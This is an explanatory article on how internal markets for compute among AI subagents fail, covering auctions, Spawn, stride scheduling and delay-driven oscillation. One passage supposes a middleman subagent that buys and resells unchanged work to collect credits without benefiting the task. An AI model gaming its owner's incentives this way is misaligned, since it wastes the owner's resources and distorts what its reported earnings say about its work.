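# How internal markets for compute among AI subagents fail

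## What an internal compute market is and what counts as failure

An internal compute market is a way of sharing out work and processing power inside a single AI system. Many systems built on large language models split a big job, such as writing a program, among several AI processes, called subagents, that work for the same owner. Usually an orchestrator, a central program or model that hands out the work, decides which subagent runs, on what, and for how long. In an internal market, the subagents bid or pay prices for work and compute instead. Compute here means any processing a subagent uses: processor time, limited calls to a tool, or tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write and that providers charge for.

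### What the subagents bid for

The older designs sell compute itself. In *Incentive Engineering* (1988), each slice of a processor's time goes to the highest-bidding process, which may use it for any purpose.

Newer designs tend to sell the right to take the next step of a task. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a subagent buys the task in its current state, works on it, and sells the result to the subagent that bids the most. The winner also pays for the compute its step uses, so a sensible bid subtracts that cost from the expected resale price.

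The operator can also pay the subagents. In the *MarketBench* experiment (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026), each subagent states the payment it wants for solving a software problem and its estimated chance of success, and the operator picks the best combination. Some "auctions" involve no payment. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) allocates each reasoning step to the model with the highest "bid", but that bid is a score computed from the model's adjusted confidence minus a penalty for cost. Such a scheme has no money to hoard or misdirect, but it can still suffer from bad estimates, as a real market can.

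### One hour and three bidders

Suppose three subagents are repairing a program and one hour of processor time is for sale. A tester would use the hour to run tests, a searcher to look for a faster method, and a drafter to write notes for users. They bid in credits, the artificial money they earn and spend. The hour is worth 12 credits to the tester, 8 to the searcher and 3 to the drafter, based on what each expects to earn by using it.

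In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A tester that bids the full 12 wins the hour but gains nothing, so it has reason to bid less, which auction theorists call shading. How much less depends on its rivals' bids. Suppose bids are in whole credits, a coin toss settles ties, and the searcher and drafter bid 8 and 3. The tester then does best by bidding 9, which gains it 3 credits. If it bid 8, it would tie and gain 4 credits half of the time, an average of only 2. The searcher can't do better either, because it would have to pay more than the hour is worth to it to win. These bids form an equilibrium, a state in which no agent gains by changing its choice.

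In a second-price auction, also called a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The tester's bid now determines whether it wins but not what it pays. It can bid its full value of 12, pay 8 and keep 4. If it considers only this sale, no other bid would leave it better off, whatever the others do.

Economists also use "equilibrium" for a state in which supply equals demand at the going price. At 5 credits both the tester and the searcher want the single hour, and at 13 nobody does. At any price between 8 and 12, exactly one subagent wants it, so supply equals demand.

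Language models do not reliably follow this logic. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o bid between 82 and 88 per cent of value whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid, although shading (bidding below value) is an error under the second-price rule. If all three bidders shade by the same fraction, the tester still wins. But if the hour is worth 9 to the tester instead of 12, and only the tester shades, a bid of 85 per cent of value is 7.65, and the hour goes to the searcher, which values it less.

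### What changes when one owner holds everything

In an open market the bidders belong to different people, who want to make money and can leave. An internal market has one owner, who issues the credits and wants only the finished task.

The credits therefore have no value of their own, and a subagent's profit makes the owner no richer. Miller and Drexler (1988) observed in *Markets and Computation* that if the user of a system owns the machine and every program that charges for its services, the currency "simply circulates". This circulation uses some compute, but they hoped the prices would supply information that helps coordinate the work.

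Issuing a currency also takes work. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues (2005), in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, list several problems with artificial currencies: heavy users run out, hoarders take credits out of circulation, and newcomers' starting grants cause inflation. They suggested using real money to avoid these problems, but that would do little for an owner whose bidders are all its own software.

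Open and internal markets differ most in how copying affects them. If a second, identical tester joins the example, the two highest bids are both 12, so under the second-price rule the winner pays 12 and makes no profit. Gemp and colleagues point out that an outside firm would have no reason to enter such a market, would never clone its own product to compete against itself, and would guard that product against copying by rivals. But a single owner can duplicate the tester at will and require both copies to bid, much as Fradkin and Krishnan required every model in their experiment to bid. An internal market can therefore keep running at zero profit, which would drive firms out of an open market.

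The owner can also read a subagent's instructions, logs and past results, and so knows far more about the bidders than an ordinary auctioneer does. Fradkin and Krishnan argue that bids can still reveal something, because even a fully documented model behaves in ways too specific to the task for anyone to predict its success and cost exactly.

Single ownership alone does not give the owner all of these powers. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2025) describes a company whose engineering teams bid for processors, memory and disk space in its own data centres. The company owns the machines, but it cannot copy the bidders, who are people with their own projects.

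### From shared machines to language models

In 1968 Sutherland proposed a futures market in which users of a PDP-1, an early shared computer, bid for time on it. According to *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (2011), each user received an amount of money that reflected the importance of the project, and users learned with practice how to bid properly. Other pricing schemes for shared computers appeared in the same years, but interest soon faded. Shneidman and colleagues attribute this to the schemes being too complex for the benefit they offered, and to most of the machines having cooperative users and a single controlling owner. This should concern anyone who builds an internal market, because such a market has a single owner by definition.

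Miller and Drexler revived the idea in 1988 under the name "agoric" systems, from the Greek word for a marketplace. They were thinking mainly of open networks, where software serves many owners, and they noted that firms make little use of internal markets because negotiation and accounting cost more than giving instructions. The idea has returned with language-model agents, which can read a task description and estimate their probability of completing the task.

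Commercial coding agents have mostly stayed with central orchestration. According to Anthropic's documentation, the main agent in Claude Code, its coding tool, decides when to delegate by reading a short description of each subagent. The tool's agent teams feature lets several sessions work independently and message one another directly, but one session still leads, assigns tasks and combines the results. In October 2026, Gemp and colleagues called the single controller the dominant paradigm. That same month, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advised developers on when to use fewer subagents and move their work into the main agent's loop, which is a step further from markets.

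Markets among subagents are still mainly research systems, and some are only partly markets. Fradkin and Krishnan call their set-up "market-like" because the operator makes the assignments and pays all the running costs. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents use and price tokens, lists dynamic token markets as a direction for future research. Evidence about how internal markets fail therefore comes from experiments, simulations, theory and older computer systems, with very little from products in daily use.

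### Four tests of failure

The owner wants only the finished task, so a market can fail in ways its own accounts do not show. Four tests cover the main kinds of failure. A market can fail any one of them while passing the other three, as variations on the example illustrate.

**Wasted compute.** A market wastes compute when another arrangement would have produced an equally good result with less. High spending alone does not prove waste, and central orchestration can also waste compute. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) compared single coding agents with agents that delegated to parallel subagents. Delegation raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. On hard tasks, however, a single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol recovered most of the gain at a fraction of the cost when one added sentence in its instructions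 told it to probe a working reference program first.

Bidding itself uses compute. Zhou and colleagues' system queries every eligible model for its confidence on every unit of work, so a job of ten units with six eligible models needs sixty queries before any work begins. Fradkin and Krishnan's market used 5.82 million tokens on 50 tasks, against 4.37 million for a single model in the same set-up, partly because several models inspected each task before one won it. The market solved more tasks, 29 against 24, but used about a tenth more tokens per task solved.

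An allocation can be stable and still wasteful. Suppose a program needs testing before anything else, the testing takes six auctioned hours, and the other two jobs can wait without harm. In each hour, the three subagents each use five minutes of processor time to inspect the job before they bid, which leaves 45 minutes for testing. The bids are always 12, 8 and 3, the tester always wins at a price of 8, and it earns credits only for real faults that it finds. No subagent could gain by bidding differently. But a quarter of the compute goes to auctions that always have the same result, and an orchestrator that simply assigned the tester would get the same work done in four and a half hours.

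**Unstable prices or allocations.** Prices or allocations are unstable if they keep changing while the task, the supply of compute and the subagents' values stay the same. A price that jumps because a deadline has moved is not a failure. Suppose the auction no longer requires inspections, and the searcher follows a crude rule of bidding 8, raising its bid to 11 after losing, then returning to 8. The tester wins every hour, but the price it pays alternates between 8 and 11. It does the same useful work as before, so the swings waste no compute and starve no subagent.

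The harm begins when another part of the system relies on the price. Miller and Drexler wanted processor prices to guide choices such as whether to store a result or recompute it. If storing a result costs 9 credits and recomputing it takes an hour of processor time, the better choice now switches every hour for no good reason.

**Starved subagents.** A subagent starves when the finished task needs its work but it cannot get the compute, or the credits to buy compute, to do that work. Losing an auction is not enough to count as starvation, because most bidders do and should lose most of the time. Suppose the notes for users have become essential, but the drafter has only 2 credits left and the price stays at 8. The tester and the searcher take all the remaining hours, improve the program in every one, and earn their credits honestly. The owner gets a better program without notes explaining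 it to users. No hours were wasted, because the program could not have become as good with fewer, but the market had no way to turn the owner's need for notes into a bid.

**Credits earned without benefit to the task.** A subagent's balance grows through actions that don't improve the finished work. Suppose the right to take the next step is for sale, and a fourth subagent buys the half-repaired program from the tester for 10 credits and sells it, unchanged, to the drafter for 12. This middleman uses almost no compute and collects 2 credits each time. The tester has covered its costs, the drafter can afford the price, and both prices stay the same from one job to the next. The owner loses nothing at first, because credits are only bookkeeping. The middleman's profit starts to matter once the middleman can outbid subagents that do useful work, or once the owner uses balances to decide which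 subagents to keep.

One cause can produce several of these failures together. Gemp and colleagues explain that when only one subagent is eligible to buy the task at some step, it bids the least that will win. The price collapses, and the subagents earlier in the chain can no longer cover their running costs. They run out of credits, while the sole buyer profits from its position instead of from better work. Granting credits to the earlier subagents would keep them running but would not reduce the buyer's unearned profit.

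## Price swings in repeated auctions for processor time

The earlier example covered a single hour, but every working internal market continues into the next. A market for processor time sells one slice after another, and the credits a subagent spends on one slice are not available when it bids for the next. This link is enough to make prices swing even when the task, the supply of compute and the subagents' needs stay the same. Two early designs help explain how, one that existed only on paper and one that ran on a network of office workstations.

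### Bids that rise while a program waits

Drexler and Miller (1988), in *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, started from a difficulty that most auctions don't have. A program must be running to decide anything, including whether to raise its bid. If a waiting program has bid 5 credits and the price stays at 8, it never runs, so it can't detect that its bid is too low. Drexler and Miller compared this to trying to "auction wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd".

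One solution, the escalator algorithm, lets a program's bid grow while the program sleeps. Before it stops running, the program gives the auctioneer a starting bid and a rate of increase. A bid that starts at 1 and rises by 2 per slice of processor time reaches 7 after three slices. The auctioneer sells each slice under the second-price rule. If the top bidder's account cannot cover its bid, the auctioneer skips that program and re-enters it with a fixed bid equal to its remaining balance.

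If the price stays at 6, a bid that starts at zero and rises by 3 per slice reaches it in two slices, so a program that keeps entering such bids runs about half the time. Drexler and Miller also worked out the steady price for a fixed set of programs that keep re-entering at zero. It equals the sum of the rates at which the waiting bids rise, because the bids together grow by that sum in each slice and the programs eventually spend everything they bid. Rates of 1, 2 and 3 would give a price of 6. The derivation assumes so many similar bids that the highest and second-highest are almost equal, which is unlikely with only three programs.

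The most serious problem they foresaw was starvation. In an open market, high prices attract more processors, so the price has a ceiling that a rising bid must eventually reach. That ceiling may not exist when an owner's supply of compute is fixed, so they proposed a cap on starting bids for such cases. Once a bid on the fastest escalator passes the cap, no new bid can get ahead of it, and only a limited number of bids remain in front. This guarantees processor time only to programs that use the fastest escalator and can pay. They left open how high to set the cap, how many escalators to run, and at what rates.

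A fast-rising bid meets the price wherever it happens to be, even at a peak, while a slow-rising bid is more likely to meet it as the price falls toward a trough. Drexler and Miller therefore expected programs in a hurry to pay more per slice of processor time. Demand for processor time changes quickly, and they wanted prices to change with it so that less urgent work would wait. Under steady demand, they expected only small fluctuations.

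If every program uses the default settings, a zero bid on the fastest escalator, the auction reduces to taking turns, and the price does not reflect which work matters. Under turn-taking, a program can get more time at the expense of the others by splitting itself into several programs. *Markets and Computation* describes this as a tragedy of the commons.

Running an auction for very short steps may cost more than the steps are worth. Drexler and Miller suggested letting small processes take turns and charging them at random moments. If charges come every 100 time slices on average, whichever process is running when one comes pays for 100 slices. Each process pays the right amount in the long run, and most turns need no accounting. But where bids depend on account balances, these large, irregular charges would probably make bids fluctuate more.

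### Spawn's auctions and its tree of credits

*Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) describes a market of this kind that researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center ran on real machines. Idle workstations sold their processor time to other people's programs. Each workstation ran its own sealed second-price auction for its next slice of time, often 60 seconds long, and the winner had the machine to itself. A lone bidder paid nothing. A task that was already running could keep the machine for another slice by paying the going price, which mattered because Spawn could not restart or move a task once it had stopped.

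A large job in Spawn formed a tree. A manager at the root started worker tasks and further managers on other machines, and those managers could start more. Credits, which Spawn counted in dollars, entered at the root at a steady rate. Each manager divided its income among its children and could hold some back, but it could not create or destroy credits.

This rule removes the reward for splitting. A job with a hundred tasks has no more to spend than a job with ten, because all its tasks share the same income. The rule also lets a job change size without central instructions. When prices are low, its tasks can afford to spread to more machines, and when prices rise, some can't pay and the job shrinks.

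Two tasks from the same Spawn job could bid against each other and raise the price that job paid. To prevent this, Spawn let a manager list other tasks as "friendly", and the auctions ignored friendly bids when setting the price. In an internal market with a single owner, if every subagent is listed as friendly, the auctions ignore all competing bids and every price is zero.

### How steady Spawn's prices were

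The measurements used Monte Carlo jobs, which are easy to split because they consist of many independent random trials. On one to nine machines, Spawn completed about 90 per cent as many trials per second as the same machines could have run without it. The overhead fell from 10.3 to 7.6 per cent when the slices doubled from 60 to 120 seconds. Waldspurger and colleagues attributed most of the overhead to heavy logging and a single shared file server. Those slices were long, however, and the researchers warned that the overhead of bidding matters more as tasks get smaller.

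Jobs received processor time roughly in proportion to their funding. In a simulated network of 36 machines, three jobs with funding in the ratio 10:5:1 received time in the ratio 12.11:4.68:1. With 64 machines and a funding ratio of 3:2:1, the time ratio was 2.95:1.77:1. The real system reacted quickly when a new job arrived with 70 per cent of the total funding. The job waited roughly two slices before winning its first, and went on to take about 60 per cent of the processor time.

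Prices were fairly steady for such a small market. Six machines, each in contact with all the others, received a total of $0.06 of funding per second, which implies an average price of $0.01 per second on each. The measured average was $0.0098, with a standard deviation of 13 per cent. For twelve real machines and 64 simulated ones, each linked to only four neighbours, the standard deviation was about 14 per cent. Price swings over time did not obviously grow with the network, though the set-ups also differed in other ways.

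The jobs and machines did not change during those measurements, so the price movement counts as instability. A 13 per cent swing would rarely change the choice between storing a result and recomputing it, unless the break-even price is close to the average.

Prices also differed between machines, especially in larger networks. Lasting price gaps appeared between identical machines when tasks could see only neighbouring auctions and managers funded all their children equally. Tasks near the root of a tree were rich and tended to start close together, while their poorer descendants clustered elsewhere. The designers removed most of the problem by having managers fund only the children on the few cheapest machines, which shifted spending towards those machines.

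Even with such funding rules, the simulated networks took a long time to even out. A machine's total revenue records all the prices it has charged, so Waldspurger and colleagues measured how much this total varied between identical machines:

| Machines | Slices elapsed | Standard deviation of revenue, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25 | about 13% |
| 36 | 30 | 18% |
| 64 | 50 | about 25% |

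The largest network had twice as much time as the smallest but still ended up about twice as uneven. These figures are running totals, so they understate the gaps at any one moment. The designers blamed the neighbours-only links, which kept tasks from finding cheap machines further away. They suggested contacting a few machines at random or passing price information up and down a hierarchy.

Some price gaps are useful. In a mixed network, the jobs ran 1.4 times as fast on one type of workstation as on another, and the faster type sold for about 1.66 times as much ($0.0053 per second against $0.0032). The faster machines were correctly priced higher, but by more than their speed advantage.

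### Three bidders and one processor

Problems in a network can have many causes, so Waldspurger and colleagues also examined a single repeated second-price auction. Three bidders receive 1, 2 and 3 credits per round, save what they don't spend, and always bid everything they hold.

Let the drafter receive 1 credit, the searcher 2 and the tester 3. All start with nothing, and ties go to the bidder with the smaller income. The first eight rounds go as follows:

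| Round | Drafter's bid | Searcher's bid | Tester's bid | Winner | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Tester | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | Searcher (tie) | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 | Tester | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | Tester | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | Searcher (tie) | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 9 | Tester | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 | Drafter | 6 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 9 | Tester | 6 |

In round 2 the searcher wins the tie and pays all 4 of its credits. In round 3 it can bid only its new income of 2, so the second-highest bid is now the drafter's 3, and the price falls.

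Over the eight rounds the bidders receive 48 credits and spend 37, which leaves 11 in their accounts. Prices start low because the accounts are still filling. The balances can't grow forever, because the bidder with the most credits wins and has to pay. In the long run the bidders therefore spend as much as they receive, so the average price must be 6 credits, their combined income per round.

The run of 6s in the table is a coincidence, not an equilibrium. The price is 6 again in round 9 and drops to 4 in round 10. If the same rules continue, the market eventually repeats itself every 45 rounds, with prices between 3 and 8 and a standard deviation of 1.14. The sharpest fall comes in round 48. In round 47, the searcher and the tester both bid 8, and the searcher wins the tie and empties its account. The next-highest bid after the tester's is then the drafter's 3, so the price drops from 8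 to 3.

These figures match the published average of 6, range of 3 to 8 (with most prices between 5 and 7), and standard deviation of 1.14. Waldspurger and colleagues also found that the standard deviation ranged from 0.82 to 1.14 depending on who won ties. Giving ties to the bidder with the larger income produces the lower figure, and after some early rounds the price repeats the sequence 5, 7, 5, 6, 7, 6 indefinitely. The tie-breaking rule, which a programmer might choose without thinking, therefore determines whether the price can halve from one auction to the next or stays within 1 credit of its average.

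The tie rule also affects who gets the processor. When ties favour larger incomes, the tester, searcher and drafter win slices in the ratio 3:2:1. When ties favour smaller incomes, they win 24, 14 and 7 of every 45 slices, or 3.43:2:1. The tester then pays about 5.6 credits per slice and the other two about 6.4. Drexler and Miller expected the opposite, that bidders with fast-rising bids would pay more. Their argument assumed that many other bidders set the price, but each of these three bidders moves it a great deal.

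### Why the price moves when nothing else does

Every bid in this example equals the bidder's current balance, and the auctioneer compares the bids immediately, so no bidder acts on old information. Fresher information can calm a market whose bidders react to out-of-date prices, but it would change nothing here. No bidder bids strategically either, because all three follow a fixed rule and ignore what the others might do.

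Prices swing because payments change the bidders' balances. The price is the second-largest balance, and each sale takes a large amount out of the largest one. The balances then grow at different rates until the next sale. A high price means that at least two bidders have gone some time without paying much, and a low price often means that one of them has just paid. The value of the work does not affect the price, so the sequence of prices would be the same even if the tester's tests became worthless.

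More bidders would probably reduce the price swings. When many bidders hold similar amounts and one bidder's balance drops, another bidder still has nearly as much to spend. Drexler and Miller assumed this situation, but a system with five or six subagents looks much more like the three-bidder example.

### Smarter bidding under a budget

Bidding everything is a crude rule, but it is unclear whether better bidders would stop the price swings. A subagent can't always afford to bid its full value over many sales, even though that is the best choice in a single second-price sale. For example, it may value every slice at 12 credits but earn only 3 per round.

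*Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) studies an auction for places in the queue of a language-model server. The auction charges each user for the harm its bids do to the others, a generalisation of the second-price rule that makes honest bids best within a single batch of requests. Over many batches, however, honest bidding can use up a budget too early. The paper's automatic bidder therefore multiplies all its values by one factor, which it lowers after spending more than planned and raises after spending less. In simulations of 60 successive auctions, this pacing reduced the total value to users by about 10 per cent compared with single auctions.

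When subagents reduce their bids by different amounts, processor time can go to one that values it less. For example, a testing subagent on a tight budget may cut its bid more than a search subagent does, and so lose a slice of processor time that it values more.

With language models, frequent changes in who comes next can waste compute as well. A server keeps intermediate results for text it has recently processed, so it saves work by handling requests with the same opening text one after another. Harris and colleagues compared a scheduler that served requests strictly from highest bid to lowest with one that grouped requests by shared text and used bids only to choose which group went first. On one set of long prompts, users waited 12 times as long, on average, for the first piece of the answer under the strict order. A processor auction that switches winners at every slice could waste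 compute in the same way.

An operator also cannot assume that paced bids will settle down. Chen, Kroer and Kumar (2021), in *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions*, proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium of pacing factors is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of problems with no known fast general method. A simple step-by-step adjustment rule that always reached equilibrium quickly would be such a method, so computer scientists think one is unlikely to exist.

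Research on advertising auctions has found that some automatic bidding rules make bids cycle. A common type of bidder tries to win as much value as it can without paying more in total than that value, so it raises its bids when it has value to spare and lowers them when it has overpaid. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) showed that two such bidders always settle if they adjust continuously, and constructed a market in which three oscillate for ever. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) showed that the bidding can also be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until the bids can't be predicted. Two bidders and two items are enough to produce chaos when the bidders adjust in separate steps.

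That last result requires large steps, so an operator could avoid it by making bidders adjust in smaller ones. Smaller steps would not prevent the chaos that Anagnostides and colleagues found, because their bidders already adjust continuously. But they designed their market to imitate a chaotic electronic circuit, so the result does not show how often ordinary markets behave this way. In both studies the bidders know their values perfectly and the items never change, so better estimates would not have steadied the bids.

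### Sharing in proportion to funding

In the three-bidder example, the auction's long-run average price equaled the sum of the incomes, and the shares were close to the ratio of the incomes. Waldspurger and colleagues concluded that a system can achieve both at once, without an auction, by switching rapidly between the bidders and giving each one time in proportion to its funding. The price then changes only when the funding changes or a bidder arrives or leaves, and nobody has to send or answer bids.

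Waldspurger's *Lottery and Stride Scheduling* (1995) turned the idea into working schedulers. Each program holds tickets, and its share of the processor equals its share of the tickets. In stride scheduling, each program also has a stride, a number inversely proportional to its tickets. With 3, 2 and 1 tickets, the tester, searcher and drafter can have strides of 2, 3 and 6. Each starts with a counter equal to its stride. The scheduler runs the program with the lowest counter, then adds that program's stride to its counter. If ties go to the program with more tickets, the order is tester, searcher, tester, tester, searcher, drafter, and this repeats, so every six time slices are divided exactly 3:2:1.

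The method spaces turns less evenly when one program has far more tickets than the rest. If one program holds 100 tickets and 100 others hold one each, it runs 100 times in a row before any of the others gets a turn. Waldspurger reduced this problem by arranging the programs in a tree of groups. He also offered a lottery version, which draws a random ticket for each slice. The lottery easily handles programs that come and go, but programs with few tickets can face long and unpredictable waits.

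Unlike an auction, proportional sharing can't give a whole slice to the bidder that values it most. In the single-hour example, the tester, searcher and drafter would receive 30, 20 and 10 minutes. If the value of the full hour to each of them (12, 8 and 3 credits) builds up evenly over time, the shared hour yields about 9.2 credits' worth of work, compared with 12 if the tester has all of it. Spawn's simple bidders would lose little from the change, because they always offer their whole balance and their bids therefore don't reveal these values. Sharing loses value only where auction bids would have followed the value of the work, and budgets make that harder to achieve.

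Fixed shares also give programs less control over timing. A program can't save up its share of the processor during a quiet period and use it before a deadline, as a bidder in an auction can do with money. Waldspurger allowed programs to transfer tickets, which restores some flexibility if one of them gives up part of its share. The only remaining price is the total funding of the active programs. The owner can use it to judge how crowded the processor is, but not which work deserves more time.

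## Oscillation and chaos from out-of-date information

Prices swung in the three-bidder auction even though no bidder acted on old information, but old information also causes swings. Suppose every subagent can use either of two processors, and a status board shows how busy each one was a minute ago. When the board shows that the first processor is nearly idle, subagents start moving there, and they keep moving there for a minute after it has filled up. Once the board shows the crowd, they start leaving, and they keep leaving for a minute after the crowd has cleared.

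Huberman and Hogg (1988), in *The Behavior of Computational Ecologies*, turned this problem into an equation. A computational ecology is a large group of programs that compete for resources with nobody in charge. Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, give the version for two resources:

df/dt = −α [ f(t) − ρ(f(t − τ)) ]

ρ(f) = ½ [ 1 + erf( (G₁(f) − G₂(1 − f)) / 2σ ) ]

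| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| f | the fraction of agents using the first resource; the rest use the second |
| α | the rate at which each agent reconsiders its choice, at random moments |
| τ | the delay, or the age of the usage figures that agents see |
| G₁, G₂ | the payoff from each resource, which depends on the fraction of agents using it |
| σ | the typical size (standard deviation) of an agent's error about each payoff |
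| ρ | the probability that an agent that reconsiders picks the first resource |

The first equation describes how agents leave and join the first resource. Of the agents that reconsider at any moment, a fraction f were using it and a fraction ρ now choose it, so usage stops changing when f equals ρ. The delay affects only ρ, because agents judge the payoffs by past usage.

The error function, erf, is a standard S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, used here to convert the gap between the payoffs into a probability. When the payoffs are equal, ρ is one half. When one resource's payoff is higher by much more than σ, almost every agent that reconsiders picks that resource. Accurate agents therefore respond more sharply to small differences than inaccurate ones do.

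### How much delay is too much

Let f* be an equilibrium, a share at which ρ(f*) = f*. Suppose ρ falls with slope β there, so that one extra percentage point of usage makes agents β points less likely to choose the first resource. If u is a small gap between actual usage and f*, the equation becomes

du/dt = −αu(t) − αβu(t − τ)

The first term always pulls usage back toward equilibrium. The second term depends on the old gap, so after usage crosses equilibrium, this term pushes it further away for a while. If β is at most 1, that push can't carry usage further from equilibrium than it has already been, and disturbances die out however long the delay.

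If β is greater than 1, there is a critical delay at which a disturbance neither dies away nor grows. To find it, try a steady oscillation, u = e^(iωt), where ω is the speed of the oscillation. Substituting this gives

iω = −α − αβe^(−iωτ)

The real parts match only if cos(ωτ) = −1/β, and the imaginary parts only if ω = αβ sin(ωτ). Squaring and adding the two conditions gives ω = α√(β² − 1), so the critical delay is

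τ = arccos(−1/β) / (α√(β² − 1))

With a longer delay, small disturbances grow into lasting oscillations. A steeper response or more frequent reconsideration lowers the delay at which this happens. Halving the reconsideration rate α doubles that delay, but agents then take twice as long to respond to real changes.

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, derived a similar limit for agents that break a rule when punishment seems unlikely, while the punishing institution works from old figures. Itkin's equation lacks the first, calming term, so even a weak response causes oscillation if the delay is long enough. Itkin also simulated 240 agents of three types. Agents that reacted immediately to the alarm level were stable without delay, but 96 per cent of their runs had large oscillations once the delay reached 8 steps. Agents with fixed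 policies never had large oscillations. Agents that learned from past punishments had them in 66 per cent of runs at a delay of 20 steps, but were often unstable without delay too.

### Two processors and a slow status board

Youssefmir and Huberman use payoffs of G₁ = 4 + 7f − 5.333f² and G₂ = 7 − 3(1 − f), where f is the fraction of agents using the first resource, with σ = 0.25 and α = 1. If the resources are processors, the first becomes more useful as subagents join, perhaps because they share stored results, until about two-thirds of them are using it, after which crowding makes it less useful. The second gets worse with every added user. With perfect information, 75 per cent of the subagents would use the first processor and everyone would receive 6.25, the highest average that any split can give.

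The subagents' errors move the equilibrium to 70 per cent, where the average payoff is 6.23. The slope β is 3.41 there, so the critical delay is 1.868 / 3.262, or about 0.57 times the average interval at which a subagent reconsiders. If that interval is ten seconds, a board more than about 5.7 seconds old will start an oscillation. Near that limit, each full cycle takes about 19 seconds.

Much older figures do more damage. If the board updates so rarely that every subagent reconsiders between updates, usage at each update equals ρ applied to usage at the previous one. If the first processor starts with 65 per cent of the subagents, its share goes to 84, 14, 90, 2 and then 60 per cent, and eventually repeats a cycle of about 50 per cent, 97 per cent and almost zero. The average payoff over that cycle is 5.2, about a sixth below its value at equilibrium. This happens even though the subagents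 choose sensibly given what the board shows, with most picking whichever processor looks better.

Long delays can also produce chaos. With the same payoffs and errors, Youssefmir and Huberman's solution was chaotic while nearly all agents used information with a delay of 5. It settled only after rewards for successful strategies had spread the agents across many delays.

### What carries over to prices

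The model has no prices. Its agents leave a crowded resource because crowding lowers their payoff. But if a posted price rises with usage, the payoff minus the price still depends on how many agents use the resource, so the same equations apply with each G replaced by that difference.

Such a price makes the response steeper. Suppose each processor charges its users a price equal to its share of the subagents, from 0 when it is empty to 1 credit when every subagent is using it. This charge is small next to payoffs of about 6, but if the posted prices are as old as the usage figures, β rises from 3.41 to 5.07 and the critical delay falls from 0.57 to 0.36. An owner who raises prices sharply on busy processors to spread the load therefore needs fresher prices as well.

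A slow subagent can act on an out-of-date price even if the board updates instantly. If it reads a price, spends a minute planning and then commits, it is acting on a price that is a minute old.

A sealed auction avoids some of this because the price comes from bids for the slice on sale. But the delay matters again when subagents use the latest prices to choose which auction to enter, as tasks in Spawn did when looking for cheap machines. The model also assumes that price or crowding responds immediately to usage. A seller that adjusts its price in steps adds another source of fluctuation, and some adjustment rules produce chaos on their own.

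### Tests on simulated agents

The equation describes a very large population, in which individual choices average out, but with six subagents, each switch moves a sixth of the demand. Kephart, Hogg and Huberman (1989), in *Dynamics of Computational Ecosystems*, therefore compared the equation with simulations of individual agents and found persistent oscillation and chaos. Billard (1994), in *Learning in Multi-Level Stochastic Games with Delayed Information*, cites their work as showing that the equation and simulations agree. The same oscillations later appeared in a more realistic simulation of future air-traffic management.

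Billard applied the same analysis of small disturbances to a harder problem, in which agents learn both whether to cooperate and what to do. In five of six cases, the predicted critical delay was within about 7 per cent of the value found by solving the full equations. In the sixth, the prediction was 22 time units and the full equations gave 18. Where the equations predicted oscillations that faded away, the simulated agents' choices usually kept fluctuating at random.

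Averaging many runs can completely hide an oscillation that is visible in the record of a single run. Billard notes that repeated runs drift out of step, so averaging them eventually flattens the swings. An owner who averages the logs of a hundred jobs might see a steady 70 per cent of subagents on the first processor, although usage in every job swung between crowded and empty.

### States that are stable but wrong

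The 1989 simulations also produced long-lived metastable states, in which a system resists small disturbances even though a better equilibrium exists. This can happen when agents gain from doing what others do. Suppose two processors each keep recently used text in memory, so that a subagent works faster where others have just used the same text. If all the subagents use the older processor, they might be better off all moving to the newer one, but the first to move would find nothing useful stored there.

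Huberman and Glance, in *Beliefs and Cooperation*, estimated how long a group takes to escape. Their agents decide whether to contribute to a common good, but usage follows the same delay equation. Without errors, the group would never leave. With errors, enough agents must happen to move at about the same time, which takes an average time of

t = constant × e^(nh/σ)

where n is the number of agents and h is the height of the barrier between the two states. If the exponential factor is 100 for ten agents, it is 10,000 for twenty with the same barrier and the same errors. Once enough agents have moved, the others follow quickly.

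This trap does not depend on old information. When agents gain from following one another, ρ rises with usage instead of falling, and Huberman and Glance found that the delay then does not affect whether an equilibrium is stable. More accurate status reports would not help the group escape either, because the group moves to the better state sooner when errors are larger. An orchestrator that knows about the better state can move all the agents there immediately.

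Engineers use the related term "metastable failure" for an overload that continues after its cause is gone. *Inside the Trap* (2026) examines a similar collapse in servers for language-model agents, in which storing text no longer saves work.

### Language models that switch together

The 1988 model assumes that agents reconsider at random moments, which spreads out their reactions. When copies of a language model all choose in the same round, their reactions are not spread out. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads in each round. Travel time was 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on the road, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes.

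In the first version, each agent saw only its own recent travel times. One run began with the agents randomly split 21 to 29 between the two roads, and their first choices changed the split to 29 to 21. All 29 agents on the slower road then moved to the faster one, and only 2 of the 21 already there left, so the next split was 2 to 48. Across ten runs, 99 per cent of agents changed roads in every round, and the average trip took 96 minutes, compared with 60.8 minutes if the agents had chosen by coin flip.

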